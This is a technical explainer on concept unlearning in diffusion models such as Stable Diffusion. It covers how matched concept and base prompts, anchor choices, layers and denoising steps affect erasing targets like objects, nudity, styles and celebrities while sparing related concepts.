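# Isolating a concept's internal signal in diffusion models for machine unlearning

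## How a diffusion model draws a concept, and what unlearning asks of it

Concept unlearning means editing a trained text-to-image diffusion model to try to stop it from producing one kind of content, called the target concept, while keeping its ability to produce everything else. The target concept might be an artist's style, nudity or a particular animal. Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a picture by removing random noise in many small steps. Developers train them on enormous collections of captioned images from the web, which include copyrighted and explicit material.

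The owner of a diffusion model may want it to stop drawing horses but keep drawing donkeys. One group of methods runs the model on a prompt that contains the target, here a horse, and on a matched prompt that does not, then treats the difference between the model's internal numbers in the two runs as the trace of the target. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the model turns a prompt into a picture.

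### From noise to picture

Training begins with a real image and spoils it. Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, write the spoiled image as

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $a_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so that a large $t$ means almost nothing but noise. The network receives the noisy image, the value of $t$ and the caption, and outputs an estimate of $\epsilon$. Training adjusts the network's weights, its learned connection strengths, until the estimates come close to the true noise. Nothing in this objective mentions horses. But no network can tell noise from picture in an image captioned "a horse in a field" unless its weights encode something about how horses look.

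Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. At each denoising step, the network estimates the noise and the sampler removes part of it. Unlearning experiments typically use 50 steps. The random seed determines the starting noise, so two prompts run with the same seed start from the same noise.

Running this process on full-size images takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) moved it into a smaller space. This design adds a separate pair of networks, called an autoencoder. The encoder compresses an image into a small grid called a latent, and the decoder expands the latent back into an image. Shrinking each side of the image by a factor of 4 to 16 worked best, because less compression slowed training and more compression lost information from the image. Denoising happens entirely on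 the latent, and the decoder turns the result into pixels once, at the end. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most unlearning research, has this design.

Two more parts of Stable Diffusion matter here. The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. The U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent grid through several stages and then enlarges it again, estimates the noise. Inside the U-Net, the prompt meets the picture in the cross-attention layers. Each position $i$ in the grid produces a query vector $q_i$; each word vector produces a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The layer computes

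$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and the softmax turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one. A position whose query fits the key for "horse" therefore takes in mostly the value for "horse".

A feed-forward layer follows attention and processes each position separately. In the simplified notation of Chavhan and colleagues, it computes $h = \sigma(W_1 z)$ and then $W_2 h$, where $z$ is the position's vector, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 such layers. The entries of $h$ are activations, numbers that the network computes while it processes an input, and they change with every prompt and denoising step. The entries of $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weights, which are set in training and stay the same for every input. An unlearning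 method can modify the activations each time the model runs, or it can change the weights permanently.

Not every diffusion model is built this way. Flux, a newer model, processes text and image in joint attention layers. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) found no block in Flux comparable to the cross-attention layer they measured in Stable Diffusion. Flux also estimates a velocity, the direction in which the latent should move, whereas Stable Diffusion estimates noise. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes several concept-erasure methods for models like Flux, but most of the evidence still concerns the U-Net.

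### Guidance is already a contrast

Every ordinary Stable Diffusion picture already depends on a comparison between a run with the prompt and a run without it. The technique is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced for models that take a class label. In a random share of training examples they replaced the label with an empty one, so a single network learned to estimate noise both with and without the condition. In a text-to-image model the prompt takes the label's place. At each denoising step the sampler queries the network twice on the same noisy latent $z_t$ and combines the answers:

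$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + \alpha\,[\,\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)\,]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt and $\alpha$ is the guidance scale. At $\alpha = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $\alpha = 1$ the result is the plain prompted estimate. Above 1, the combination also moves away from the unprompted estimate, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains. Wang and colleagues generate all their Stable Diffusion images with $\alpha = 7.5$, so the term in brackets is multiplied by 7.5.

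There is good theoretical reason to think that this term is related to the concept. If both estimates were exact, Bayes' rule would make their difference proportional to the gradient of $\log p(c \mid z_t)$, up to sign. Stepping along that gradient is the quickest way to make the latent recognisable as a picture of $c$. Ho and Salimans caution that a real network's estimates are not exact, and that their difference is in general not the gradient of any classifier.

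Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) looked at the bracketed difference more directly in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. For a number of prompts, they took the difference at step 10 of 50, magnified it tenfold and passed it through the decoder. The resulting images showed recognisable styles and attributes of the prompted concepts. These images are illustrations rather than measurements, but they were encouraging enough to build on. Giving the difference a negative sign pushes the picture away from the concept.

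However, guidance compares "a horse in a field" with an empty prompt, so the difference includes the field as well and doesn't isolate the horse.

### What counts as unlearning

*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Mai and colleagues, 2025) defines unlearning by the edited model's outputs. Let $G$ be the edited model, $q$ a prompt and $F$ a recognition model that names what an image shows. The edited model should satisfy $F(G(q)) \neq c^\star$ for every prompt that contains the target $c^\star$, and $F(G(q)) = c$ for every prompt that contains some other concept $c$. So "a horse in a field" must no longer yield a horse, and "a donkey in a field" must still yield a donkey, which makes donkey a retained concept. The definition doesn't specify what should replace the horse, so a cow or an empty field would be acceptable.

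The edit must also take much less compute than training a new model. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained from scratch on data without explicit images, which took about 150,000 GPU-hours, and this did not work very well. On a standard set of risky prompts, Gandikota and colleagues found that version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts and version 2.0 still produced 417.

Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard for removal, requiring the probability of a horse to stay below some small $\varepsilon$ for every prompt, even those without the word "horse". The prompt "A jockey at the racetrack" doesn't mention a horse, but the unedited model will usually draw one. If an edited model also draws one, the target has leaked. An edit that only disables the word "horse" can satisfy Lee and colleagues' condition but fail this one badly.

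Concept unlearning differs from the older problem called machine unlearning, which aims for a model that behaves as if particular training items had never been present. Gandikota and colleagues note that the older methods assume an identifiable set of data points, whereas a visual concept may come from a large and unknown part of the training data. For example, nobody has a list of the images from which Stable Diffusion learned to draw horses, and such a list would have to include pictures of polo matches and equestrian statues. Achieving one goal also doesn't guarantee the other. If the influence of one photographer's horse pictures were deleted, the model would still draw horses well. Traces of all those pictures may also remain in a model that no longer draws horses.

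### Why edits spill over

The definition is harder to meet because the model doesn't store "horse" separately from other concepts. The overlap starts with the prompt. According to Wang and colleagues, text encoders often treat a prompt much like an unordered bag of words, so "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack" can together evoke a horse without the word itself. Donkeys also appear in much the same contexts as horses, and the prompts "a horse in a field" and "a donkey in a field" differ by only one word.

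Activations also overlap. The same researchers estimated that about 41 percent of the horse activations they sampled had a donkey activation close by. A donkey is therefore a neighbour concept, a retained concept near the target in meaning or in activations. The horse also enters the image through self-attention, in which positions of the image exchange information. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of a car, only one of which had "car" in its prompt. The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word, while self-attention helped to form the car in both pictures.

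The same weight matrices process every prompt, so editing them to erase one concept can damage others. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten object classes, one per edited model, by retraining weights outside the cross-attention layers. On average, a classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2 to 12.6 percent on the erased class and from 78.2 to 63.2 percent on the other nine. Erasing the French horn did the most harm, lowering accuracy on the other classes from 75.8 to 49.4 percent. Those classes included churches, gas pumps and a species of fish, so some of the damage has little to do with similarity between concepts. Similarity does make the damage worse, however. Lee and colleagues found that the closer a retained concept's text embedding was to the target's, the less of the concept survived.

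This loss of retained concepts is called collateral forgetting, and it tends to grow as leakage shrinks. Wang and colleagues show both effects with the concept "horse". After erasure with Gandikota and colleagues' method, the model no longer drew a horse when the prompt named one, but it still drew horses when prompted about jockeys. It could also still draw donkeys. A more aggressive method, STEREO, stopped the jockey prompts from producing horses but ruined the model's drawings of donkeys.

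### What two matched prompts should reveal

A method that could tell which activations and weights belong to the horse might spare the donkey. *Forget-It-All* (Deng, Hui and colleagues, 2026) looks for this separation with a pair of prompts. The concept prompt, "a golf ball on the table", contains the target, and the base prompt, "a table", leaves it out. Both make the network compute the table, the lighting, the background and whatever else a plausible photograph requires. Subtracting what the network computes on the base prompt from what it computes on the concept prompt should cancel the common part. The remainder, called the prompt contrast, should belong to the golf ball. An unlearning method can then delete the weights that stand out in the contrast, subtract the contrast from the activations during generation, or retrain the model against it, and leave the rest alone.

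The argument rests on two assumptions, and the first is that the prompts match apart from the concept. Even the golf ball pair is imperfect, because one prompt describes a small object lying on a surface and the other a bare table, so the contrast may pick up "something is on the table" along with the golf ball. The pictures can also differ in unrelated ways. Chavhan and colleagues fix the seed so that both runs begin from the same noise, but after the first step each run works on its own latent, and the second table may end up with different legs. Guidance avoids this problem because it computes both estimates on one latent at every step. Better wording and averaging over many pairs can reduce such mismatches.

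The second assumption is that the target has a separable part, and careful prompt wording may not be enough to isolate it. Subtracting "a field" from "a horse in a field" may well cancel the field, but the remainder includes four legs, hooves and a long muzzle, which donkeys also have, as well as whatever is peculiar to horses. If the model draws both animals with largely the same activations, even a contrast that removes the field completely will still capture much of the signal for donkeys.

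### The usual tests

Most papers check whether an object has been erased using Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes from the ImageNet photo collection, such as golf ball, French horn and church. Researchers generate images of each class and count how often a standard classifier, ResNet-50, identifies the class correctly. Unlearning should leave accuracy low on the target class and high on the other nine. Accuracy before unlearning also matters. In Gandikota and colleagues' test, the classifier recognised only 15.6 percent of the unedited model's cassette players, so there was little to erase.

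The usual test for nudity is I2P ("Inappropriate Image Prompts"), a collection of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, often without explicitly asking for them. A detector called NudeNet counts the exposed body parts in the generated images. Counts from different papers are hard to compare. For the same unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, Gandikota and colleagues report 796 and Deng and colleagues report 743.

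Researchers usually measure general image quality using 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with written descriptions. The CLIP score rates how well each generated image fits its caption, using a network trained to match pictures with text, and higher is better. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the overall statistics of the generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. Neither score is a sensitive test for collateral forgetting, because both summarise results over thousands of captions on many subjects. A model could lose the ability to draw donkeys with hardly any change in either score. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity, FID improved from 14.50 to 13.68, which they suggest may be because COCO contains no nudity.

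## Writing the concept prompt and the base prompt

Any difference between the two prompts can affect the contrast, so researchers build their pairs from templates. A template is a fixed sentence with a blank, which they fill with different everyday words to place the target in several settings.

### Templates and seeds

Deng and colleagues use these templates in *Forget-It-All*:

| Kind of target | Concept prompt | Base prompt | Some words for the blank |
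|---|---|---|---|
| Object | "a golf ball in a …" or "a golf ball near a …" | "a …" | lawn, library, bridge, table |
| Nudity | "a photo of a naked …" | "a photo of a …" | man, woman, doctor, lawyer |
| Artistic style | "a … in the style of Van Gogh" | "a …" | cat, bicycle, clock, guitar |

Their lists contain 30 places, 18 kinds of people and 30 objects, but they consider five well-chosen words enough for any one target.

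Chavhan and colleagues had written very similar pairs for *ConceptPrune* in 2024. They put most objects "in a" scene, but churches and garbage trucks "near a" place, presumably because both are too large for a room. Their list of scenes can still produce prompts such as "a gas pump in a bag". A model may draw only the bag, which leaves almost no contrast between the pair.

Chavhan and colleagues use the same seed within each pair, which matters because the starting noise strongly influences a picture's layout. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of a target and its proposed replacement from the same noise, and the backgrounds were similar while the main object changed. With different seeds, a table might be on the left in one picture and on the right in the other, and the contrast would include that difference in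 position.

### What the base prompt leaves in the contrast

Suppose the target is the English springer, a breed of spaniel, and the concept prompt is "an English springer in a park". Three possible base prompts leave very different things in the contrast:

| Base prompt | What should cancel | What should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | Only what the model draws without instructions | The breed, dogs in general and the park |
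| "a park" | The park | The breed and dogs in general |
| "a dog in a park" | The park and most of what dogs have in common | The springer's coat, ears and build, compared with the model's usual dog |

The object templates above use only a place as the base. When Chavhan and colleagues erased the English springer with such pairs, they noticed that a few related dog breeds disappeared too. This would be expected if the contrast included dogs in general, although breeds that share activations with the springer could be affected even with a better base. Putting "a dog" in the base also has a drawback, because the model has to draw a particular dog, perhaps a golden retriever, and the contrast then includes how springers differ from that breed.

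The right base prompt therefore depends on what the owner wants to keep. An owner who wants to remove all dogs can use a prompt that mentions only the park, but one who wants to keep the other breeds needs a base prompt that also mentions a dog.

In *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that unlearning nudity can also suppress the concept "person", so that the model no longer generates people. A base prompt such as "a photo of a woman" should help, because the woman appears in both runs and her part of the signal cancels out.

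The style template is weaker in this respect because "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" calls for a painting, whereas "a cat" will often produce a photograph. The contrast then includes painting in general as well as Van Gogh's style. Shirkavand, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models*, give a better-matched pair, "a painting of a woman in the style of Van Gogh" and "a painting of a woman".

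### Choosing an anchor for retraining

Methods that retrain the model also use the base prompt to determine what appears in the target's place. They train the edited model to respond to the concept prompt as the original model responds to the base prompt. The replacement is usually called the anchor concept. Shirkavand and colleagues explain that it can be something related to the target, such as "cat" for "Grumpy Cat" (a cat famous on the internet), or an empty prompt.

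Bui and colleagues ran the most informative comparison of anchors, using 25 ImageNet classes in five groups that included dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. In each group they erased one class seven times, each time with a different anchor. To measure the damage, they generated 500 images of every class and counted how often the correct class was among a ResNet-50 classifier's top five predictions.

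In all five groups, the best anchor for preserving other concepts was a closely related class, such as the Clumber spaniel for the English springer, another dog breed. The broader category "dog" still harmed related breeds, and broad anchors also erased some targets less completely. Unrelated anchors did about as much damage as an empty prompt. A synonym did the least damage but was also the worst at erasing the target, because replacing "garbage truck" with "waste collection vehicle" hardly changes what the model draws. The same pattern held in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

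A classifier's mistakes can help find a suitable relative. For 500 generated pictures of English springers, ResNet-50 listed the Clumber spaniel among its ten best guesses 315 times and the border collie 39 times.

Bui and colleagues also automated the choice of anchor by searching 100 candidates during training. When ChatGPT supplied the candidates, the search replaced "church" with "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine", which are too close to the target. With ChatGPT's candidates, the erased class was missing from the classifier's five best guesses in only 42 percent of images, compared with 93 percent when the candidates were ImageNet class names. Recognition of the retained classes fell only from 96 to 94 percent with the ImageNet names. *AdvAnchor* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also generates anchors automatically, to ease the trade-off between removing the target and preserving other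 concepts.

These results don't transfer directly to methods that delete weights or subtract activations, because those methods use the base only to work out what to remove and never train the model to draw it. A synonym would be a bad base for them too, because almost nothing would remain after the subtraction. Using a Clumber spaniel as the base might spare other dogs, but the small remainder might be too weak to stop the model from drawing springers. Bui and colleagues tested only retraining, so their experiments don't show whether this would happen.

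### An opposite as the base

To control the gender of people in a picture, Chavhan and colleagues used another kind of base prompt, one that names the other gender. They found the weights that make a person look male by pairing "a photo of a man" with "a photo of a woman", "a photo of a father" with "a photo of a mother", and so on. Swapping the two prompts in each pair finds the weights for "female".

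The base prompt "a photo of a person" doesn't mention gender, but it may still produce a man, because diffusion models tend to draw men for some professions and women for others. The base run would then use many of the same "male" weights as the concept run, and those weights would partly cancel. A base prompt that names the opposite gender avoids this and still keeps a person in both pictures.

Chavhan and colleagues tested the edit on 35 professions, using CLIP to classify the gender of the person in each image. Compared with the unedited model, the gender flipped in 87 ± 12 percent of cases. Sometimes the person disappeared instead, mostly in professions that the model strongly associates with one gender, such as carpenter and secretary. One of the eight pairs also doesn't contrast the two genders, because the list of male words includes "person", which is paired with "female".

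### Badly matched pairs

Every pair made with Deng and colleagues' object template has the same mismatch as the golf ball pair, because the template drops the rest of the sentence along with the object. "A golf ball near a bridge" becomes "a bridge", so the bridge moves from the background to the centre of the picture. The contrast can then pick up weights that the model also needs to draw other small foreground objects, such as cups and shoes. One remedy would be to keep the sentence and replace only the object, as in "a cup near a bridge" or "a shoe near a bridge". Averaging over several replacements would limit the influence of any one. The nudity template is much better matched, because its two prompts differ by a single adjective.

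A base prompt can also produce the target without naming it, as the jockey prompts do with horses. Subtracting "a racetrack" from "a horse at a racetrack" could therefore cancel part of the horse, and an edit based on the difference would miss that part. Deng and colleagues' list of places includes "lawn" and "clubhouse", which carry the same risk because they look like natural settings for a golf ball. Generating a few pictures from the base prompt alone would reveal the problem.

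Rewording the prompts works less well for narrow concepts. *SuMa*, which presents a method for erasing concepts such as one celebrity or one cartoon character, compares attention maps in its supplement. These maps show which parts of the picture a word influences. They differ clearly between a naked woman and a dressed woman, but hardly at all between Grumpy Cat and an ordinary cat. The paper gives this as the reason DUO, a method that trains on pairs of original and edited images, is suited to erasing nudity but not Grumpy Cat.

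Using a more distant replacement, "Grumpy Dog", made prompts for Siamese, Persian and Ragdoll cats produce dogs. The larger difference was mostly the difference between cats and dogs, so the edit applied to every cat. The evidence is limited to a few example images, and attention maps show only where a word acts, so Grumpy Cat may still stand out from other cats in activations that these maps don't show.

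### How many samples to average

Deng and colleagues' method section specifies 50 generated samples for the contrast, whereas their experiments use 10. They also tested smaller and larger numbers:

| Samples per concept | Accuracy on ten erased object classes | Nudity detections | Style prompts with a lower CLIP score after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 36 | 80.1% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 35 | 82.6% |
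| 5 | 2.0% | 33 | 83.1% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 32 | 83.4% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 32 | 83.4% |

The unedited models scored about 90 percent on the objects and 743 on nudity, so even one sample is enough for most of the reduction in these scores, and there is little reason to use more than ten.

Deng and colleagues also conclude that their method is stable under changes in grammar, context and phrasing. The test doesn't support this, because it varied only the number of samples. Suppose pair $k$ gives the contrast $d_k = s + m + r_k$, where $s$ is the signal of the target, $m$ is a mismatch that every pair shares, and $r_k$ is an accident of that pair. The average over $K$ pairs is

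$$\bar d = s + m + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

If the accidents are independent and average out to zero, the last term shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. Adding more samples does not change the shared mismatch $m$. For example, if every base prompt drops the foreground object, every pair has the same error.

A bad base prompt would mainly hurt neighbour concepts, so Deng and colleagues' test would probably not reveal one. It measured how well the targets disappeared and how well images matched their captions overall. A more useful test would compare several differently worded templates and check the neighbours after each edit.

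### Varying the context

Many retraining methods specify the target with a single keyword or short phrase, such as "a photo of Barack Obama". Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Concept is More Than a Word* that this covers only a small part of what the model has learned about the concept. Their remedy, Diversified Unlearning, adds the same context to the target and its anchor. For the actor Henry Cavill, it might pair "a photo of Henry Cavill waving" with "a photo of a man waving". Both prompts include waving, so the training doesn't push the model to unlearn it.

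They ask a language model for candidate contexts and generate several images from each with different seeds. A recognition model checks the images, and they keep only the prompts that consistently produce the target. This check would also reject the gas pump in a bag.

Pham and colleagues added varied contexts to several existing methods. In one experiment, they erased ten celebrities at once and had a vision-language model rate how closely each generated face resembled the real person. Adding contexts to Gandikota and colleagues' method lowered the average rating for the erased celebrities from 11.8 to 5.5 percent of the maximum. The average for 15 celebrities that the model should still draw rose from 31.7 to 46.2 percent. With the same method, adding contexts also reduced nudity detections from 377 to 212.

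Varied contexts did not improve every result. When Pham and colleagues used them to erase five object classes at once with Bui and colleagues' method, the erasure rate rose from 65 to 95 percent, but recognition of the retained classes fell from 94 to 76 percent. In methods that rewrite the cross-attention weights directly from text embeddings, full contextual prompts erased the contexts too, including ordinary ones such as "smiling". For these methods, Pham and colleagues instead blended 0.1 percent of a related phrase, such as "a man", into the embedding of the celebrity's name.

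Training on varied contexts also made some methods less effective on the simplest prompts. In the five-object experiment, the share of images from which Gandikota and colleagues' method erased the target fell from 93 to 69 percent when the prompt only named the object, but rose from 64 to 86 percent when the prompt added context. Unlike the original version, the new one had not trained on the bare name, so the obvious thing to try is adding it to the varied prompts.

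More elaborate contexts helped only up to a point. Pham and colleagues tested four levels of complexity on Henry Cavill, and the third gave the best balance between erasure and preservation. A typical prompt at that level has him listening to a man beside a bookshelf. Erasure got worse at the fourth level, where he jogs across a bridge at dawn next to a man in a campaign T-shirt. They attribute this to the bridge, the light and the second man dominating the image and diluting the signal of the actor's identity. The number of prompts mattered much less, and results were stable between 5 and 50.

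These prompts vary the setting but always name the target, which may be why they do less to prevent leakage. Pham and colleagues erased the video game character Mario with another retraining method and then described him, without his name, as a short Italian plumber with a red hat and a moustache. Varied contexts reduced the resemblance rating only from 38.1 to 33.8 percent. Covering such descriptions probably requires concept prompts that describe the target without naming it, each paired with a base prompt that changes the description as little as possible.

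### A checklist for a matched pair

A pair for a new target should meet these conditions before anyone measures activations:

- The two prompts have the same sentence structure, setting and medium, and differ only in the target.
- The base prompt contains whatever the model must keep. If other dog breeds should survive, there is a dog in it.
- Test images from the concept prompt reliably show the target, and test images from the base prompt don't.
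- Both runs start from the same seed.
- The set includes the bare name of the target and five to ten short, plausible contexts.
- A second template with different wording gives a similar contrast. If it doesn't, the wording is probably part of what the contrast measures.

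## Choosing where and when in the model to measure the difference

A diffusion model computes new activations in every layer at every denoising step, so even a well-matched pair of prompts produces far more differences than an unlearning method can use. Anyone designing a method therefore has to choose where in the model and over which range of steps to measure the difference. This choice affects how much of the target concept the contrast picks up and what kind of edit it can guide.

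### Four places to subtract

The earliest place to measure the difference is the text embedding, the list of vectors that the text encoder makes from the prompt. Subtracting the embedding of "a table" from that of "a golf ball on the table" requires no image. The result captures how the two prompts differ but contains no information about how the model draws a golf ball, and it stays the same at every denoising step. It suits edits to the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, which read the embedding directly. A method can also edit the encoder itself. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) retrains only the encoder's first block, where earlier experiments had located most of the information about visual attributes. The edited encoder also works in Flux.

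The next place to measure is the cross-attention output, which is what each position in the image takes in from the prompt. The contrast here therefore depends on the partly generated image as well as on the words. Averaging it over positions and prompt pairs gives one vector for each layer and step, which a method can subtract while the model generates an image. This contrast misses information that contributes to the golf ball through other parts of the model, such as the self-attention that helped to form the car in Gandikota and colleagues' example. Averaging over positions also weakens the signal of a small object such as a golf ball, which may cover only a few positions.

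In the feed-forward layers, information from the prompt has already mixed with information from the picture. Each entry of $h$ is the response of one hidden unit at one position, and the contrast shows which units respond more strongly when there is a golf ball. The next step multiplies entry $h_j$ only by column $j$ of $W_2$, so a method can trace the contrast to particular weights and delete them. However, the contrast also includes every other change in the picture, such as a shadow or a different table leg, and a strong response doesn't prove that a unit helps produce the golf ball.

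The last place is the final noise prediction:

$$\Delta_t = \epsilon(z_t, c_{\text{concept}}) - \epsilon(z_t, c_{\text{base}})$$

The noise-prediction difference $\Delta_t$ is the bracketed term from classifier-free guidance, with the base prompt in place of the empty one. It combines the effects of all the layers, so it includes every route from the prompt to the picture but doesn't show which layer or weight is responsible. It therefore suits retraining, which doesn't require identifying those weights in advance. Pham and colleagues divide most unlearning methods into those that train on the noise prediction and those that change the cross-attention weights. A sampler can also subtract $\Delta_t$ during generation without changing the weights.

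### What the text encoder responds to

A text encoder's output depends strongly on which words a prompt contains and only weakly on what the prompt says about them. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?* using prompts that told Stable Diffusion to forget a target, such as Van Gogh, and then requested a picture of it. For ten targets, they measured the cosine similarity between the embedding of the whole prompt and that of a plain description such as "a photo of" the target. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

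The instruction lowered the similarity by only 0.045 on average. This drop probably came from the rewording, because a control prompt that repeated the target had a comparable similarity. Removing the target's name from the prompt lowered the similarity by 0.241, whereas removing words such as "forget" raised it slightly. During denoising, the share of cross-attention on the target's name fell by about 0.004, and the pictures matched the target almost exactly as well as before.

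These prompts are contradictory because they combine a request to draw something with an instruction to forget it. But Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tried asking only for an image that used nothing associated with Van Gogh, and their examples still show his influence.

A base prompt that names the target, such as "a table without a golf ball", is unsuitable because most of the target's signal would cancel in the subtraction. With a base prompt that omits the name, the contrast at the text encoder should be large, but it mostly reflects the presence of the target's name. An edit based on that contrast may have little effect on prompts that imply the target without naming it, such as "a jockey at the racetrack" when the target is a horse.

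Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, measured how much a method loses by relying on text embeddings. From the same prompts, they derived two sets of directions for each target, one from the embeddings and one from cross-attention activations collected during denoising. On new prompts that expressed the target, the activation directions had about five times the recall of the embedding directions. Collecting activations takes more computation because the model has to generate images. The edit can still be permanent and require no extra computation later, since Moon and colleagues write the result into the cross-attention weights.

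### Deleting weights and shifting activations

Deng and colleagues compared several places inside the network directly. They used the prompt contrast to score weights in six kinds of matrix and deleted the highest-scoring weights from one kind at a time:

| Edited matrices | Accuracy on ten erased objects | CLIP score after erasing objects | Nudity detections | CLIP score after erasing nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
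| Second feed-forward | 1.9% | 29.46 | 32 | 31.18 |
| First feed-forward | 7.0% | 27.82 | 56 | 30.50 |
| Cross-attention keys | 38.9% | 29.74 | 126 | 31.40 |
| Cross-attention values | 73.4% | 30.83 | 240 | 31.80 |
| Self-attention keys | 78.4% | 30.72 | 205 | 31.70 |
| Self-attention values | 80.8% | 30.91 | 190 | 32.00 |
| None | 90.3% | 31.42 | 743 | 31.34 |

The second feed-forward matrix is clearly the best place to delete weights. Deng and colleagues also conclude that deleting weights there harms image quality the least, but all four attention edits have higher CLIP scores, possibly because they removed less. The fairer comparison is with the first feed-forward matrix, which did worse on both removal and image quality.

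Results for individual objects varied widely around the averages. Deleting weights from the cross-attention keys almost eliminated garbage trucks, reducing accuracy to 0.7 percent, but left French horns at 97.8 percent. The choice of location also mattered less for nudity than for objects, since even the worst location cut detections by about two thirds.

Chavhan and colleagues chose the same matrix in 2024 because research on language models had found feed-forward units that specialise in particular tasks. If a hidden unit responds mainly to golf balls, deleting its outgoing weights should remove golf balls from the generated images and change little else.

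Cross-attention looks much more promising in Wu, Lu and colleagues' *RASteer* (2026), a method that leaves the weights alone and subtracts a steering vector from the cross-attention outputs. When they erased the cartoon dog Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of images that CLIP recognised as Snoopy fell from 98.3 to 10.8 percent. They then repeated the test on different groups of layers:

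| Steered layers | Snoopy still recognised | Van Gogh's style still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Low only | 10.8% | 35.8% |
| Middle only | Above 96% | Above 96% |
| High only | Above 96% | Above 96% |
| Low and middle | 10.8% | 32.9% |
| All | 10.8% | 32.9% |

Steering the high layers in addition to the low and middle ones made no difference to erasure, but it changed the images of retained concepts more. In the Snoopy test, the FID between those images and images from the unsteered model was 70.8 with all layers steered and 61.7 with only the low and middle ones. Wu and colleagues still steer every layer by default, to avoid choosing layers separately for each model. Their text doesn't define the three groups, which makes the result hard to reuse, because "low" in a U-Net could mean the first layers or the ones with the lowest resolution.

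The two results are compatible because deleting weights and shifting activations are different edits. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, each number in a cross-attention value is a sum of 768 terms, one for each entry of a word's vector. If "golf ball" is spread fairly evenly over those entries, deleting 1 percent of the weights removes about eight terms from each sum, and the other 760 still carry nearly all of the signal. Subtracting a steering vector removes the signal after the summing, however many weights contributed to it. Cross-attention can therefore be a good place to shift activations even if it contains few weights worth deleting. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly, and the two used different targets.

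A large contrast in a layer doesn't guarantee that an edit there will work. Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Steps Matter*, measured the contrast in all 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the parallel units that make up its cross-attention layers. For objects, the top five heads accounted for 22.3 percent of the total, and heads in the middle of the U-Net dominated. Yet steering only the middle layers did almost nothing in Wu and colleagues' test. "Middle" may not cover the same layers in both studies, or the middle layers may respond to a Snoopy that earlier layers have already begun to generate. Finding out whether an edit to a layer works requires making the edit and looking at the images.

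### Why the first steps matter

Chavhan and colleagues found that measuring the contrast over the first 10 of 50 denoising steps was enough to erase most targets. Deng and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their own scoring method. The finding applies only to measurement, since both groups then delete the weights for all 50 steps.

Most of the variation in a natural image comes from broad shapes and areas of colour, whereas the added noise is equally strong at every scale. A very noisy latent therefore loses its fine detail, and only the broadest features stand out, so the early steps settle the layout, the main object and the overall colours. Once the latent contains a rough horse, later steps can sharpen that shape with less help from the prompt.

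*SPARE* (2026) demonstrates this by swapping the prompt partway through generation. If the prompt changes from "green apple" to "red apple" after the first few steps, the apple stays green. The point at which a swap stops working varies with the concept.

Early measurements also give a cleaner comparison, because the two pictures have had less time to drift apart in ways unrelated to the target.

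How quickly the contrast fades depends on the kind of target. Bandara and colleagues tracked it at the cross-attention output for 36 concepts, using six prompt pairs for each and 30 denoising steps:

| Kind of target | Step by which half of the contrast has appeared | Step by which 90 percent has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly unsafe content, such as nudity or gore | 4.2 | 13.6 |
| Objects | 6.3 | 18.1 |
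| Artistic styles | 8.7 | 22.4 |

The order was the same in SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. Styles probably last longest because they include brushwork and texture as well as a palette, and the model adds fine texture late. The first 10 of 50 steps correspond roughly to the first 6 of 30. By then, about half of the contrast for objects has appeared, but less than half for styles. That is evidently enough to find useful weights in most cases, though anyone erasing a style has good reason to measure for longer.

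Edits that act only during generation also work best early. Bandara and colleagues suppressed the cross-attention components most closely tied to nudity and tested the model on prompts designed to elicit it. The unedited model produced nudity for 69.8 percent of the prompts. Suppressing the components in steps 0 to 5 lowered this to 37.9 percent, while suppressing them in steps 20 to 30 lowered it only to 67.4 percent. Suppressing them at every step lowered it to 18.5 percent, so the early steps alone achieved most of the reduction. Nudity is also among the targets whose contrast fades fastest, so this case favours early editing.

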